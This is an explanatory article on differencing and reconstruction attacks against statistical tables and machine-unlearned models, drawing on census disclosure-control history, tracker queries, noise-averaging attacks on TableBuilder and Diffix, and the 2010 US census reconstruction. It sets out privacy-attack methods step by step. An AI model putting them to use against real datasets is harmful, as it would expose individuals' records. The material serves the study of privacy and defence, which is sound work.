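# Differencing attacks on unlearned models and the lessons of statistical disclosure control

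## What it means to delete data from a model or a table

In a differencing attack, someone compares two releases that differ by a few people's data in order to learn about those people. The releases can be two editions of a statistical table or two versions of a machine-learning model, and deletions often produce such pairs. Suppose a hospital releases a model trained on its patients' records, then releases an updated model after one patient asks to have her record removed. A stranger with only the new model may learn nothing about her, but one who also kept the old model can compare the two, which differ only because of her record and some randomness in training.

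Statistical agencies have faced a version of this question for about half a century. They publish aggregates, such as counts, sums and averages over many records, and use methods called disclosure control to avoid revealing facts about individuals. Research on deleting data from models, or machine unlearning, dates from a 2015 paper by Cao and Yang.

### The right to erasure

Much of the demand for deletion comes from privacy law, above all the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). Under Article 17, a person can require an organisation to erase their personal data "without undue delay" if one of six grounds applies, such as that the organisation no longer needs the data or that the person has withdrawn the consent the processing relied on.

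People often use their right to erasure. In 2025, 32 European data protection authorities looked into how organisations handle erasure requests, and 764 organisations answered their questionnaire. *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026), the European Data Protection Board's report on the results, found that organisations had trouble deleting data from back-ups and that some relied on weak anonymisation instead of deleting data.

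One exception to the right to erasure matters for tables. An organisation may refuse a request if it needs the data for statistical purposes and erasure would make those purposes impossible or seriously impair them. Recital 162 of the regulation (EUR-Lex) also describes the result of statistical processing as "not personal data, but aggregate data". A statistics office will therefore rarely have to republish a count because one respondent wants to be removed. Tables still change between editions as offices correct errors and add late returns, so there are still two releases to compare.

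The legal position is less settled for models. Article 17 concerns personal data and does not mention trained models. In an opinion on AI models, the EDPB (2024) said that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and that regulators should judge case by case whether a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous. If it does not, deleting a person's row from the training file may still leave information about them in the model.

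### How a record gets into a model, and how to take it out

The simplest model is an average. If a hospital predicts every new patient's blood pressure from the mean of 1,000 past patients' readings, each reading contributes a thousandth of its value to the prediction. The hospital can remove one patient's contribution exactly by subtracting their reading from the total and dividing by 999.

Removing a record from a neural network is harder. Training starts from arbitrary weights. The training program takes a few records, computes the network's outputs for them, measures the error, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. It then repeats this with the next few records, many thousands of times. Each record contributes to some of the shifts, and every later shift starts from weights that earlier records have already changed. A patient's record therefore influences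 all the weights rather than a particular group of them, usually faintly, but more strongly if the record was unusual or the program processed it many times.

Exact unlearning means retraining without the deleted data, or any procedure that gives the same result. Because training involves random choices, "the same result" has to mean the same distribution over possible models. Xue, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Forgetting*, write it as follows. Let A be the training procedure, D the original data and D_f the records to delete. The updated model w′ must satisfy

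w′ ~ A(D \ D_f),

so that it is a draw from the models that training on the remaining data could have produced. Full retraining meets the condition by construction, at a high cost. Developers can cut the cost by planning for deletions in advance. In a scheme called SISA they split the training data into separate shards, train one sub-model on each and combine the sub-models' predictions. When someone asks for deletion, they retrain only the sub-model whose shard held that record. With 20 equal shards, that is roughly a twentieth of the work.

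Approximate unlearning relaxes the condition. The developer adjusts the trained model so that it behaves roughly as if it had never been trained on the deleted data. One family of methods aims for weights close to those of a retrained model, for example by estimating how far the deleted records shifted the weights and reversing that shift. Another aims only for similar behaviour on inputs related to the deleted data, even if the weights differ. Developers of large language models mostly have to use approximate methods, since full retraining costs too much. A common one, gradient ascent, runs the training step backwards on the unwanted text, so that the model becomes worse at predicting it.

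Researchers have tended to treat the choice between exact and approximate unlearning as a trade-off between safety and computation. *Breaking the Gold Standard* (Wu, Pang and colleagues, 2025), which presents an attack on exact unlearning, describes the method as widely regarded as the "gold standard". Many assumed that exact unlearning would resist attempts to extract the deleted data.

### A condition on the new version only

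Both kinds of unlearning place a requirement on the updated model, but not on the original and updated models taken together. A small example from *Machine Unlearning as Private Retroactive Algorithms* (Kaplan, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) shows what follows from that. A counter publishes the number of records in a database at each of six time steps. Someone adds record *a* at step 1 and two copies of record *b* at step 2, then deletes one copy of *b* at step 3 and the other at step 5. The counter reads 1, 3, 2, 2, 1, 1. Had *b* never been added, it would have read 1 at every step.

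The two histories agree from step 5 onward, so the deletion counts as exact. An observer who arrives at step 5 cannot tell that *b* was ever there, but one who recorded the 3 at step 2 knows that two records were added and later deleted. The definition of exact unlearning allows this, because perfect retraining determines the new output but does not limit what the sequence of outputs reveals. The same problem arises with sums. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (Cohen, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) notes that anyone who sees an exact total before and after Alice's deletion learns her entry exactly.

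Cohen and colleagues reject the defence that Alice accepted the exposure by asking for deletion, if she knew the risk. They point out that a deletion can also expose people who never asked for one. The defence is doubtful even for Alice, since few people who send an erasure request will have heard that it might expose them. Unlearning still benefits her, because anyone who sees only the new model sees one without her record. Kaplan and colleagues suggest treating unlearning as a way of keeping data up to date, and requiring privacy separately.

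### Who holds both versions

Old versions of a model often remain after new ones are released. When a developer publishes a model's weights for download, copies stay on other people's disks, and Wu and colleagues observe that users often save earlier snapshots for fine-tuning (further training on their own data). A model offered only through a programming interface (API) stays on the developer's servers, but users can save its outputs. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy*, assume an attacker who queries such a model about a record, stores the results and queries again later. If the outputs are the same, no deletion took place and there is nothing to attack, but if they differ, the attacker knows that the developer has updated the model. For language models, the attacker may have saved logits, the raw scores used to choose each next word, from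 an earlier attempt to extract the same text.

Developers also keep old versions. *TRACE* (2026), a study of text reconstruction from language models, gives rollback, auditing, debugging and staged deployment as the usual reasons, so engineers, platform operators and auditors may all have legitimate access to the model from before and after a deletion. In federated learning, where many participants train a shared model without pooling their data, every participant may receive the successive versions. If one participant's deletion is the only update between two versions, the difference mostly reflects that participant's data. Some of these cases are only a theoretical concern, since an engineer who can open old snapshots can sometimes open the training data too. Downloaded weights are harder to deal with because developers cannot recall them.

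Providers run most models on their own servers, so a user cannot see whether a provider has honoured a deletion request. Xue and colleagues survey methods for checking, some of which test the model's responses while others examine its parameters. A user or auditor who compares responses from before and after the deletion collects the same material as an attacker, so a provider who blocks access to the old version to stop the attacker also makes the check harder.

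### What an attacker can learn

Membership inference means deciding whether a given record was in a model's training data. Membership can itself be sensitive information. Chen and colleagues give the example of a model that researchers build from the clinical records of patients with a certain disease, say to work out drug doses. Anyone who learns that a person's record was used to train the model learns that the person has the disease. The usual attack relies on models' tendency to do better on their training records than on new ones. The attacker submits the record, notes how much probability the model assigns to the correct answer, and takes a high value as a sign of membership.

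Researchers grade such attacks by AUC (area under the curve), the chance that the attack gives a randomly chosen member (a record that was in the training data) a higher value than a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect attack scores 1. Suppose an attack assigns 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 to three members, and 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2 to three non-members. The member has the higher value in eight of the nine pairs of a member and a non-member, all except 0.4 and 0.7, so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

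An attacker with two versions of a model can use the differences between their outputs as well as the outputs themselves. Chen and colleagues tested this on a decision tree, a simple model that sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no tests. The usual attack on the original model scored close to 0.5, while their attack on the original and unlearned models together scored 0.89. Deletion therefore exposed information about who was in the training data that an attacker could barely detect from the original model alone.

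Membership inference works on aggregates too. *Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing* (Abowd and Hawes, 2022) gives the example of genome-wide association studies, which look for genetic variants linked to a disease. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had allowed researchers to publish the average frequency of each variant among their participants because it believed that averaging over many people protected each of them. In 2008 Homer and colleagues showed that, with good data on the general population, they could tell from those averages whether a particular person's genome was in the patient group. Within weeks the NIH restricted access to studies whose participants had not given informed consent to publication.

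A reconstruction attack recovers the content of individual records from published aggregates or from a model. The attacker treats every published figure as a constraint on the hidden records, and when there are enough detailed figures, few sets of records fit them all. Deletion can make reconstruction much easier. In *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning*, Bertran, Tang and colleagues (2024) recovered deleted records almost perfectly from linear regression models, which are so simple that they might not otherwise have raised privacy concerns.

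The success of these attacks depends on the attacker's access to the model. A white-box attacker has the model's parameters, while a black-box attacker sees only its outputs, which may be detailed probabilities or just a single label. *TRACE* compares the two directly on a small language model, using batches of eight deleted texts. An attacker with the parameters could look up which words' internal representations had changed, and so which words the deleted texts contained, and recovered 76% of the texts exactly. An attacker with only word-by-word probabilities from both versions of the model had to search the entire vocabulary and recovered 55%.

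### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a guarantee that one person's data changes the probability of any output only slightly. Take a randomised procedure M, which might publish a table or train a model, and two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set B of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ B] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ B] + δ,

and the same holds with D and D′ exchanged. The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the guarantee, and smaller is stronger. The number δ (delta) is a small allowance for failure, which the simplest versions set to zero.

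At ε = 0.5 and δ = 0, e^ε is about 1.65, so adding or removing one person's record makes any output at most about 1.65 times as likely. If a table would show a certain figure with probability 10% without a person's record, it would show that figure with probability between about 6% and 16.5% with it. An attacker who starts out thinking the person is equally likely to be in the data or not can be at most about 62% sure, after seeing the output, that she is in it.

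Organisations usually achieve differential privacy by adding random noise. Adding or removing one person changes a count by at most 1. With ε = 0.5, a standard method adds noise that shifts the count up or down by 2 on average. That makes little difference to a city's count but can badly distort the count for a street of five people.

The formula covers only what M releases. If M releases only the original model, the guarantee does not extend to an updated model that someone later trains on the same records. Two releases at ε = 0.5 can together have an ε of 1, which raises the factor from 1.65 to about 2.72. To limit differencing, the inequality has to hold for both releases jointly, so Kaplan and colleagues apply it to the entire sequence of outputs.

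## How subtracting published statistics exposes one person

A firm with eight staff publishes their total annual pay, 412,000. One of them leaves, and the next report gives 361,000 for the remaining seven. The leaver earned the difference, 51,000, and any colleague who has both reports and knows who left can work it out.

The same arithmetic works for any statistic that adds up over records. If S(D) is the total over a dataset D, and x is the record that leaves, then

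S(D) − S(D \ {x}) = the value in x.

A count is a total of ones and zeros, so if the number of staff on long-term medication falls from three to two in the same quarter, the leaver was taking it. An attacker can turn an average back into a total by multiplying it by the headcount. Rounding the averages makes the result less precise but still reveals the approximate salary. If the firm had published average pay to the nearest hundred, 51,500 for eight staff and 51,600 for seven, the attacker could still work out that the leaver earned between 50,050 and 51,550.

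The subtraction isolates one person only if nothing else changed between the two reports. If two people left, it gives their combined pay, but either of them can subtract their own salary to learn the other's. Denning and Schlorer's *Inference Controls for Statistical Databases* (1983) gives this as a reason to treat even a figure about two people as sensitive.

A single release can contain two statistics whose difference exposes one person. Denning and Schlorer's example is an engineering department with one female professor. If the university publishes the total salary of the department's professors and the total for the men, anyone can subtract to get her salary.

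### Overlapping ages and overlapping maps

Pairs like this often appear by accident, when two tables group people in slightly different ways. *Privacy risk in GeoData* (Abdollahi Lorestani, Ranbaduge and Rakotoarivelo, 2024) gives the example of one table about people aged 20 to 25 and another about people aged 20 to 24. Subtracting the second from the first leaves the 25-year-olds. If a village has 46 people in the wider band and 45 in the narrower one, it has only one 25-year-old, and subtracting any column that both tables share gives that person's value.

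Geographic boundaries cause more trouble than age bands, because many organisations draw their own over the same ground. Suppose a census office publishes tables for a district of 430 people and for a planning zone of 426 that covers the same area except for one farmhouse. Both areas are large, but subtracting one from the other leaves a household of four. In the 1991 British census, the 24 questions on the form produced about 10,000 published counts for each enumeration district, a small area of a few hundred people. A subtraction like this could therefore reveal a lot about the household.

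The 1991 census had a rule against publishing small-area statistics for fewer than 50 people, but subtracting statistics for overlapping areas could get around it. Oliver Duke-Williams and Phil Rees studied how often this would happen in an analysis published in 1998. The University of Leeds' project summary, *Statistical Disclosure Control*, describes DIFFGEOG, software that overlaid two sets of areas and looked for leftover pieces below the minimum. Publishing tables for postal sectors as well as enumeration districts created no such pieces. Regular grid squares did, so the researchers varied the size of the squares until each one held enough people.

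Openshaw, Duke-Williams and Rees, who worked on the project, did not think the danger was serious. In *Measuring Confidentiality Risks in Census Data* (1997), they pointed out that differencing broke an arbitrary minimum-size rule, and that nobody knew how much protection the rule gave. The census office had also altered the published counts at random. To identify a person, an intruder would need outside information as accurate as the census, coded in the same way and from the same date. The three researchers still accepted that a census office should plan for the worst case, because it had promised confidentiality without qualification.

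For the 2001 census, the Office for National Statistics (ONS) produced exact counts only for one set of small areas and for larger areas built from whole ones. For nearly all other boundaries, it assigned each small area entirely to whichever side held most of its people, so anyone using those boundaries gets approximate figures. Subtracting one published area from another then leaves only whole small areas, each above the minimum size. National Records of Scotland's *Disclosure Control* also gives this protection as the reason for having one set of areas, with a minimum of 20 households and 50 residents for key tables.

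### Trackers

A fixed set of tables limits the subtractions a reader can do, but a database that answers questions on request lets users choose which groups to compare. By the 1970s, researchers were asking whether a minimum group size could protect such a database. A user describes a group, for example women in the mathematics department, and receives a count or a total. If the group has fewer than k members, the system gives no answer. It must also refuse questions about groups that include nearly everyone, because a user could otherwise ask about everyone, then about everyone except one person, and subtract. In a database of n people, the system therefore answers only for groups of between k and n − k people.

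In 1979 Denning, Denning and Schwartz, in *The Tracker*, showed that this rule almost never works. Their method uses a group T, the tracker, which is large enough for the system to answer questions about it and about everyone outside it. To count a forbidden group C, the attacker asks about two groups that are large enough and combines the answers:

count(C) = count(C or T) + count(C or not T) − count(everyone).

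Here "C or T" means everyone in C, T or both. Each person in C falls into both groups on the right, and everyone else falls into exactly one, so the sum of the two counts includes everyone once and the members of C a second time.

The paper tests this on an imaginary college with 12 employees, where the system answers only queries about groups of two to ten people. An attacker wants to find out the salary of an employee called Dodd, and knows that Dodd is a woman and a professor of computer science. The attacker uses "men", a group of seven, as the tracker. The system won't answer a query about all 12 employees, but the attacker can get the total by adding the answers for men and for women.

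| Group | People | Total salary |
|---|---|---|
| Men, or female computer science professors | 8 | $119,000 |
| Women, or female computer science professors | 5 | $90,000 |
| Everyone (men plus women) | 12 | $194,000 |
| First row plus second row, minus third row | 1 | $15,000 |

Because the count is 1, Dodd is the only person who fits the description, and the $15,000 is her salary. The same tracker works for everyone else in the database. Schlorer's older method needed a new tracker for each target. For Dodd, that method subtracts the statistics for the four women who are not computer science professors from those for all five women.

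A tracker has to contain between 2k and n − 2k people, so that adding the few members of C to it, or to the group outside it, keeps either group within the limits. Raising k makes trackers harder to find but soon makes the database useless. With k = 4, the college's system would answer only for groups of four to eight people, but Denning and colleagues still recovered Dodd's $50 political contribution from four such answers, using a pair of trackers. They proved that a tracker exists whenever the records fall into at least 2k + 1 distinguishable types, provided n is at least 4k. Real records are usually far more varied than that. In one medical database, ten characteristics were enough to tell 98% of the patients apart.

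They concluded that an agency cannot promise both complete secrecy and exact statistics for any group a user chooses. They also assumed that nobody updates or deletes records during an attack. Deletion makes the attacker's work easier, because the editions before and after it already cover two large groups that differ by one person. The firm with eight staff could refuse to report on fewer than five people and still reveal the leaver's salary.

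### Hiding and rounding cells

The simplest rule agencies use to protect the cells of a table is to leave small counts blank, but readers can often work out a missing count from the rest of the table. If an agency reports that 20 residents of a town have a certain illness and that 17 of them are men, but hides the count of 3 women, anyone can recover it as 20 − 17.

Agencies usually respond with secondary suppression, hiding some harmless cells as well so that the totals no longer determine the sensitive one. In a two-way table this normally takes a rectangle of four hidden cells, because each hidden cell needs another in its row and another in its column. Denning and Schlorer print a table of 165 people in which one cell holds a single person. Suppose the agency hides that cell and three others that contain 2, 3 and 0. If the sensitive cell contains x, a reader can work out from the totals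 that the others contain 3 − x, 4 − x and x − 1. None of these can be negative, so x is 1, 2 or 3. The reader can't tell the exact count but learns that the cell is not empty. To hide that too, the agency has to choose partner cells with larger counts or hide more of the table.

Finding a good set of counts to hide takes a lot of computation, and Denning and Schlorer warned that changes to a database quickly make the choice out of date. Suppose three hospital wards have 3, 4 and 13 patients with an infection, and the hospital publishes only the 13 and the total of 20. The two hidden counts add up to 7. One of the 13 patients then asks for her record to be deleted, and in the next edition the hospital hides the first and third wards instead and publishes the 4. Neither edition reveals a hidden count on its own, but a reader with both can subtract 4 from 7 and learn that the first ward has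 3.

Rounded counts can still expose one person. If an agency rounds every count to the nearest five, removing one person usually makes no visible difference, since 25 and 24 both appear as 25. But 23 also appears as 25, and 22 appears as 20. If the published figure drops from 25 to 20 after a single deletion, the reader knows that the true count fell from 23 to 22 and that the deleted person was in that cell. Rounded totals can also reveal that a cell is not empty. When two cells both appear as 0 and their total appears as 5, each cell is at most 2 and the total is at least 3, so each contains at least one person.

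Random rounding, which rounds each count up or down at random to a neighbouring multiple of five, is somewhat harder to undo. Both kinds of rounding reduce accuracy considerably. In 2024 the Office for National Statistics (ONS) tested its "10-5 rule", which hides counts below ten and rounds the rest to the nearest five, on a sample from the 2011 census. In a table with five variables, the rule changed more than 80% of the counts and added about ten times as much total error as the method the ONS used for its 2021 census.

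### Swapping and keyed noise in the 2021 census

The 2021 census of England and Wales let users build their own tables online, so its designers could not inspect every table in advance. In 2023, the Office for National Statistics described the three methods it had combined to protect the data, one of which was meant to guard against differencing.

Agencies swap records before they make any tables. The ONS looked for households with rare characteristics and exchanged their locations with those of similar households, nearly always in the same local authority. It matched them on household size to keep population totals correct. It swapped between 7% and 10% of households. According to Shlomo, Tudor and Groom, the advantage is that an agency has to swap only once and can then treat every table it makes from the swapped records as protected.

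Swapping does not stop an attacker from subtracting one table from another. All the tables come from the same swapped file, so they agree with each other and the difference between two of them is exact. The attacker gets the record of a real household, but that household may not live where the table puts it. An intruder who knew that the Office for National Statistics (ONS) had swapped 8% of households could treat any apparent discovery as 92% likely to be right. The UK Statistics Authority's *Annex A. Transparency of SDC methods and parameters* (2022), a paper by the census designers, gives this as the reason for keeping the exact rate private. Unusual households, which an intruder could most easily recognise, have more protection than the average rate suggests because the ONS aimed to swap all of those it judged risky.

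The ONS protects against differencing with a kind of noise called cell key perturbation. It gave each person's record a permanent random number. To fill a cell in a table, the software counts the people in it and adds up their random numbers. It then uses the count and the sum to look up the error to add in a prepared list. The error is usually zero and otherwise a small whole number. A cell in another table that contains the same people gets the same error, so a user learns nothing new by asking again. If two cells differ by one person, their sums differ and their errors are in effect independent.

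An attacker who subtracts one cell from another therefore gets a wrong answer if either count has an error. If the office changes a share p of the cells, it affects a share 1 − (1 − p)² of the differences. The designers calculated that they would have to change 13.4% of cells to affect a quarter of differences, and 29.3% to affect half. The ONS later reported that it had changed about 14% of the counts in a typical table, which by the same formula affects about 26% of differences and leaves the rest exact. The share of exact answers may be higher in a real attack, because the method changes large counts less often than small ones, and a differencing attack usually starts from large counts. The noise therefore leaves most results correct but makes the attacker unsure of each one, and swapping adds further doubt about every household.

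The designers also worried that an attacker could remove the noise, which they called "unpicking". In a small table with totals, a single wrong cell makes one row and one column fail to add up, revealing the error's location and size. A table with two rows and two columns has nine figures including the totals, so at an error rate of 12.5% it would contain about one error on average. Protecting tables that small would have taken far more noise, so the designers accepted the risk. They argued that such tables contain little detail, that one of their own researchers had needed sustained effort to unpick the noise, and that the underlying records would still be swapped even without it.

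The ONS's last protection was a set of automatic checks on the tables that users request. For the smallest areas, a table can have at most four variables and must average at least one person per cell. UK Data Service's *Census 2021 Outputs* illustrates the need for these checks with an area that has only one pet elephant. Anyone who knows the owner can find the count of one in every table that includes type of pet, and so build up the rest of the owner's record.

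The strength of all these settings is a matter of judgment. The UK Statistics Authority's *EAP215 Statistical Disclosure Control and Differential Privacy* (2024) describes the balance between protection and usefulness as "usually based on a qualitative judgment of risk". The ONS tested its judgment by asking "friendly intruders" to try to identify people in the planned tables. Although the intruders knew about the protections, they were on average 74% confident in their claims, and some were completely certain. The ONS took this as a warning that people may confidently make false claims, which can also harm the person they name and public trust in the census.

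### Averaging the noise away

If a system adds a fresh random error each time it answers, a user can ask the same question a hundred times and average the answers to estimate the true one. Repeatable noise blocks this by adding the same error whenever a question covers the same group of people, but a user can still ask different questions whose true answers add up to the same number.

Asghar and Kaafar (2019), in *Averaging Attacks on Bounded Noise-based Disclosure Control Algorithms*, attacked the method behind TableBuilder, the Australian Bureau of Statistics' online tool for making census tables. The method adds an error within a fixed range, for example between −2 and 2, and shows small counts as zero. Suppose an attacker wants the true number of men in a town, and the tool lists them in twelve age groups. The attacker splits the age groups into two sets and asks for the number of men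 in each. The two answers add up to the true total plus two errors. There are 2,047 ways to make this split, and each set contains different people, so each gets a new error. Averaging the sums from 200 splits reduces the typical error from 2 to about 0.14, so rounding to the nearest whole number almost always gives the exact total.

An attacker can find the count for a single age group by subtracting the exact total without that group from the exact total with it. This also recovers counts that the tool hides, because the attacker never has to ask about the small group alone.

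For ethical reasons, Asghar and Kaafar ran the same algorithm on an artificial dataset instead of attacking the real census. The algorithm added errors of up to 2 and hid every count of four or less. With 400 questions for each of the 107 values in one column, they recovered all 107 counts, including the six hidden ones. With 100 questions each, they recovered 104. The attack needed more questions when the error range was wider, but it still worked. On a second dataset, with errors of up to 5, they recovered about 93% of the counts from 500 questions each. Keeping the range secret did not help, because they could work it out from the differences between the totals and the sums of their parts.

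The Australian Bureau of Statistics acknowledged that the attack applied to TableBuilder. It said it would limit how many questions each user could ask, offer unregistered guests only highly aggregated data, and monitor the usage logs. Asghar and Kaafar doubted that this would be enough. Averaging the answers to a hundred questions per value removed most of the noise, so a useful limit would have to be very low, and an attacker could hide the questions used in the attack among ordinary ones. They thought the error had to grow with the number of questions, roughly in proportion to its square root, as it does under differential privacy. The British table builder limits detail, which reduces the number of sums an attacker could average, and the result would still describe swapped records. But its noise has the same weakness.

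### When the noise gives the answer away

The same group of people always gets the same error, so a changed error shows that the group has changed. Researchers had described a simple attack of this kind on the TableBuilder method before Asghar and Kaafar. Suppose an attacker knows that all but one of the residents of a building are retired and wants to know whether the last one is too. The attacker asks for the number of residents, then for the number of retired residents. If the last resident is retired, the two groups are identical and so are the answers, errors included. If the answers differ, the attacker learns that the resident is not retired, without needing to know the size of any error.

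If a statistical office deletes one person's record and publishes a table again using the same random numbers to add noise, cells that never included that person keep the same count and the same error. Any cell that changes must have included them, so a reader can compare the two editions to learn that person's characteristics. Noise that protects well against differencing within one edition can therefore expose a deleted person once a second is published.

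A commercial product called Diffix used a more elaborate form of repeatable noise. It sits between an analyst and a private database, and its makers said it allowed unlimited questions with little noise while meeting the European standard for anonymous data. Diffix adds two errors for each condition in a question, such as "age is 37". One depends only on the wording of the condition, and the other also depends on which people the question selects. Diffix gives no count for very small groups.

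Gadotti, Houssiau and colleagues (2018), in *When the Signal is in the Noise*, showed how to cancel most of this noise. Suppose an attacker knows that Bob is the only person in the database aged 37 in a certain postcode, and wants to learn whether he has HIV. The attacker asks how many people in the postcode do not have HIV, then asks the same about those who are not 37, and subtracts. If Bob has HIV, neither question includes him, so both select the same people and nearly all the errors cancel. If he does not, only the first question includes him, and the errors that depend on the group selected remain in the difference. With five known facts about Bob, the variance of the difference is 2 if he has HIV and 12 if he does not. A large difference in either direction therefore suggests that he does not have HIV, and similar pairs of questions about other facts give more evidence.

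This attack was about 90% accurate on artificial data built to suit it, but only 64% to 69% accurate on four more realistic datasets, where guessing would score 50%. The makers of Diffix acknowledged the attack but said it was impractical because real data rarely met its assumptions.

Gadotti and colleagues then strengthened the attack by adding conditions that don't change who is selected, such as "age is not 15" in a database of adults. Each condition changes the noise, but if Bob is in neither group, the changes cancel. The attacker asks roughly ten variations of the question and checks whether the differences stay nearly the same. The attack also includes an automatic check of whether a person is vulnerable. Across the four datasets, it correctly inferred the secret fact for 87% to 97% of all the people tested. A version using at most 32 questions per person covered about 55% of people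 and was 91.7% accurate, so a limit on questions would have to be very strict to prevent the attack.

Gadotti and colleagues ran these tests on their own implementation of the Diffix method, written from its published description, not on the product itself. Their results still undermine the claim that the method was enough to make data anonymous. They did not argue that every system must use differential privacy, and suggested that providers could monitor queries, require users to log in, and limit the conditions a query can contain.

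### Publishing again after records have gone

Most of this work assumes a database that doesn't change. Denning and Schlorer discussed changing databases briefly in 1983 and thought that changes could "probably be ignored" unless the people asking for statistics could also update the records. A right to erasure gives everyone in the database a limited power to update it. Shieh and Lin (1999) note in *Auditing user queries in dynamic statistical databases* that an early scheme for checking each new question against all the earlier ones had to forbid updates, because otherwise the time and storage it needed would grow without limit.

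In 2007 Xiao and Tao proposed a rule called m-invariance for organisations that repeatedly publish individual records as people join and leave. A hospital might remove names, then put its patients into small groups and publish only each group's age range and list of diseases. Suppose Bob has an ulcer, and the first release puts him in a group with Alice, who has flu. Someone who knows Bob's age can tell that he has either an ulcer or flu. Alice then has her record deleted, and the second release groups Bob with a new patient who has asthma. From this release, the same person can tell that Bob has either an ulcer or asthma. Together, the two releases reveal that he has an ulcer, because it is the only disease on both lists.

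Under m-invariance, every group must contain at least m people, all with different diseases, and a person who stays in the data must always be in a group with the same set of diseases. Bob's second group must therefore list an ulcer and flu again. If no other patient with flu is available, the hospital adds a counterfeit record and states how many counterfeits there are. Someone who compares all the releases has at most a 1 in m chance of naming Bob's disease, so with m = 2 the chance stays at one half. The drawback is that some published records are false. The rule covers people who join and leave, but not people whose diseases change.

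For databases that answer questions with counts, Xiao and Tao looked for a method that stays safe against someone who has kept every earlier answer. Their method, described in *Dynamic Anonymization*, produces a new anonymised version of the records for each question and is meant to answer any number of questions accurately.

Deletions can also expose people when an organisation applies them in one place but not another. After a European court ruling in 2014, people could ask Google to remove certain links from the results of searches for their names. Google at first removed the links from its European sites but left them on google.com. Anyone could search for a name on both and look for links missing from one, without needing a saved copy of the old results. In 2016, Minhui Xue and colleagues (a different group from the Xue and colleagues cited earlier) studied removed links to British news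 stories. They identified who had made the request for 80 of 283 pages already known to be delisted. They also found two pages whose delisting was not publicly known, and the names of the people who had requested it.

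## How many published tables together rebuild individual records

A reconstruction attack uses all the published figures together, whereas subtraction combines them two at a time. Suppose a census office publishes four facts about a block with three residents: their median age is 30, their mean age is 44, two of them are women, and the women's mean age is 27. The three ages add up to 132 and the women's ages to 54, so the third resident is a man of 78. He is older than both women, so the median age of 30 belongs to the older woman. The other woman is 24.

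Each figure rules out some possible sets of ages. If we know only the median and mean, the youngest resident could be any age from 0 to 30. The youngest resident's age determines the oldest's, so there are 31 possible sets. The facts about the women eliminate all but one.

Suppose the man later has his record erased. The office removes his row, and every later table describes two residents. Anyone can still work out from the tables already published that a man of 78 lived there, so an attacker does not need a second edition to compare them with. The office can take the old tables off its website but cannot recall other people's copies. Erasure therefore protects him only in later tables, and the office can protect him in the earlier ones only by building in the protection before it publishes them. These four figures contain the same information as the three records, although EU law describes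 statistical results as aggregate data rather than personal data.

### Why small errors do not prevent reconstruction

Offices often publish inexact figures, but small errors often do not prevent this kind of reasoning, as Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim showed in *Revealing Information while Preserving Privacy* (2003). They considered a database that holds one yes-or-no fact about each of n people, such as whether they have a certain illness. An attacker can ask how many people in any chosen group have the illness, and each answer is wrong by at most E. If E is well below the square root of n, the attacker can rebuild almost the whole database with about n(log n)² questions about randomly chosen groups and a realistic amount of computing.

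A simpler result from the same paper helps to explain why. Suppose the attacker asks about every possible group, then searches for a list of yeses and noes that fits all the answers to within E. The true list fits, so the search will find something. Suppose the list it finds wrongly marks m ill people as healthy. For the group of exactly those m people, the true count is m and the count from the wrong list is 0. Both counts are within E of the answer the attacker received, so m can be at most 2E. The same limit applies to healthy people marked as ill, so the list is wrong about at most 4E people in total. With 10,000 people and errors of up to 100, it is right about at least 96% of them.

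Nobody could ask about every possible group drawn from 10,000 people, but asking about random groups works nearly as well if the errors in the answers are smaller. If a list is wrong about 1,000 of the 10,000, a random group contains about 500 of those people. Mistakes in opposite directions partly cancel, but the list's count for the group still typically misses the true count by about 16, or half the square root of 1,000, and by more if most of the mistakes go the same way. If the answers are wrong by at most 3, the list fits an answer only when it misses the true count by 6 or less, which happens at most a third of the time. After about 7,000 random questions, almost certainly no list with 1,000 or more mistakes still fits all the answers, even though there are 2^10,000 possible lists. If the answers could be wrong by 100, the square root of 10,000, a miss of 16 would not rule out the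 list.

A computer cannot check that many lists one at a time. Dinur and Nissim avoided the need to do so by letting each person's value be any number between 0 and 1. The problem then becomes a linear program, a search for numbers that satisfy a large set of simple inequalities, which standard software solves quickly. Rounding each number to 0 or 1 gives the reconstructed database.

The proof does not depend on where the errors come from, so it covers rounding as well as random noise. But it assumes that the attacker chooses the groups, and in a census the office defines them by street, age band and racial category. The theorem therefore cannot establish whether a particular set of census tables is enough to rebuild the records.

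### Rebuilding the 2010 US census

The US Census Bureau tested whether its own 2010 tables could be turned back into individual records. The tables contained more than 150 billion figures about 308.7 million people. Many of the figures described single census blocks, the smallest areas the Bureau uses, some of which have only one resident. The Bureau had swapped some households between locations before making the tables, but otherwise relied on combining people into totals to protect them. Its rules for publishing individual records were stricter, allowing only a 10% sample and no area with fewer than 100,000 people. Those rules would have protected very little if someone could rebuild the records from the tables.

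Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023), in *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, used 34 sets of tables covering sex, age, race and ethnicity (Hispanic or not). Most of the tables described blocks, and the rest described tracts, which are made up of blocks. In effect, the unknowns are the numbers of residents of each possible kind, for example non-Hispanic White men aged 25 to 29. Every published count is a sum of some of these unknowns, and each unknown must be a non-negative whole number. Problems of this kind are called integer programs, and the team used commercial software for solving them to find records that fitted all the counts in each tract and block.

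One example is a block in Jefferson County, Alabama, with 16 residents. One table shows a single man aged 67 to 69. Another, which covers only White residents, also shows one man in that age range, and a third shows that nobody on the block is Hispanic. Anyone who knows that a 68-year-old man lives there can therefore learn his race and ethnicity as recorded in the census file. Similar reasoning determines the other 15 records.

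A set of records that fits the tables is not necessarily the right one. The researchers therefore wrote a second integer program to find the two solutions that differed most. If these were the same, only one solution existed, and an attacker could establish this from the published tables alone. The researchers found a single solution for 70% of inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people. Across the country, at most 20.1% of the records in any solution could differ from the file used to produce the tables.

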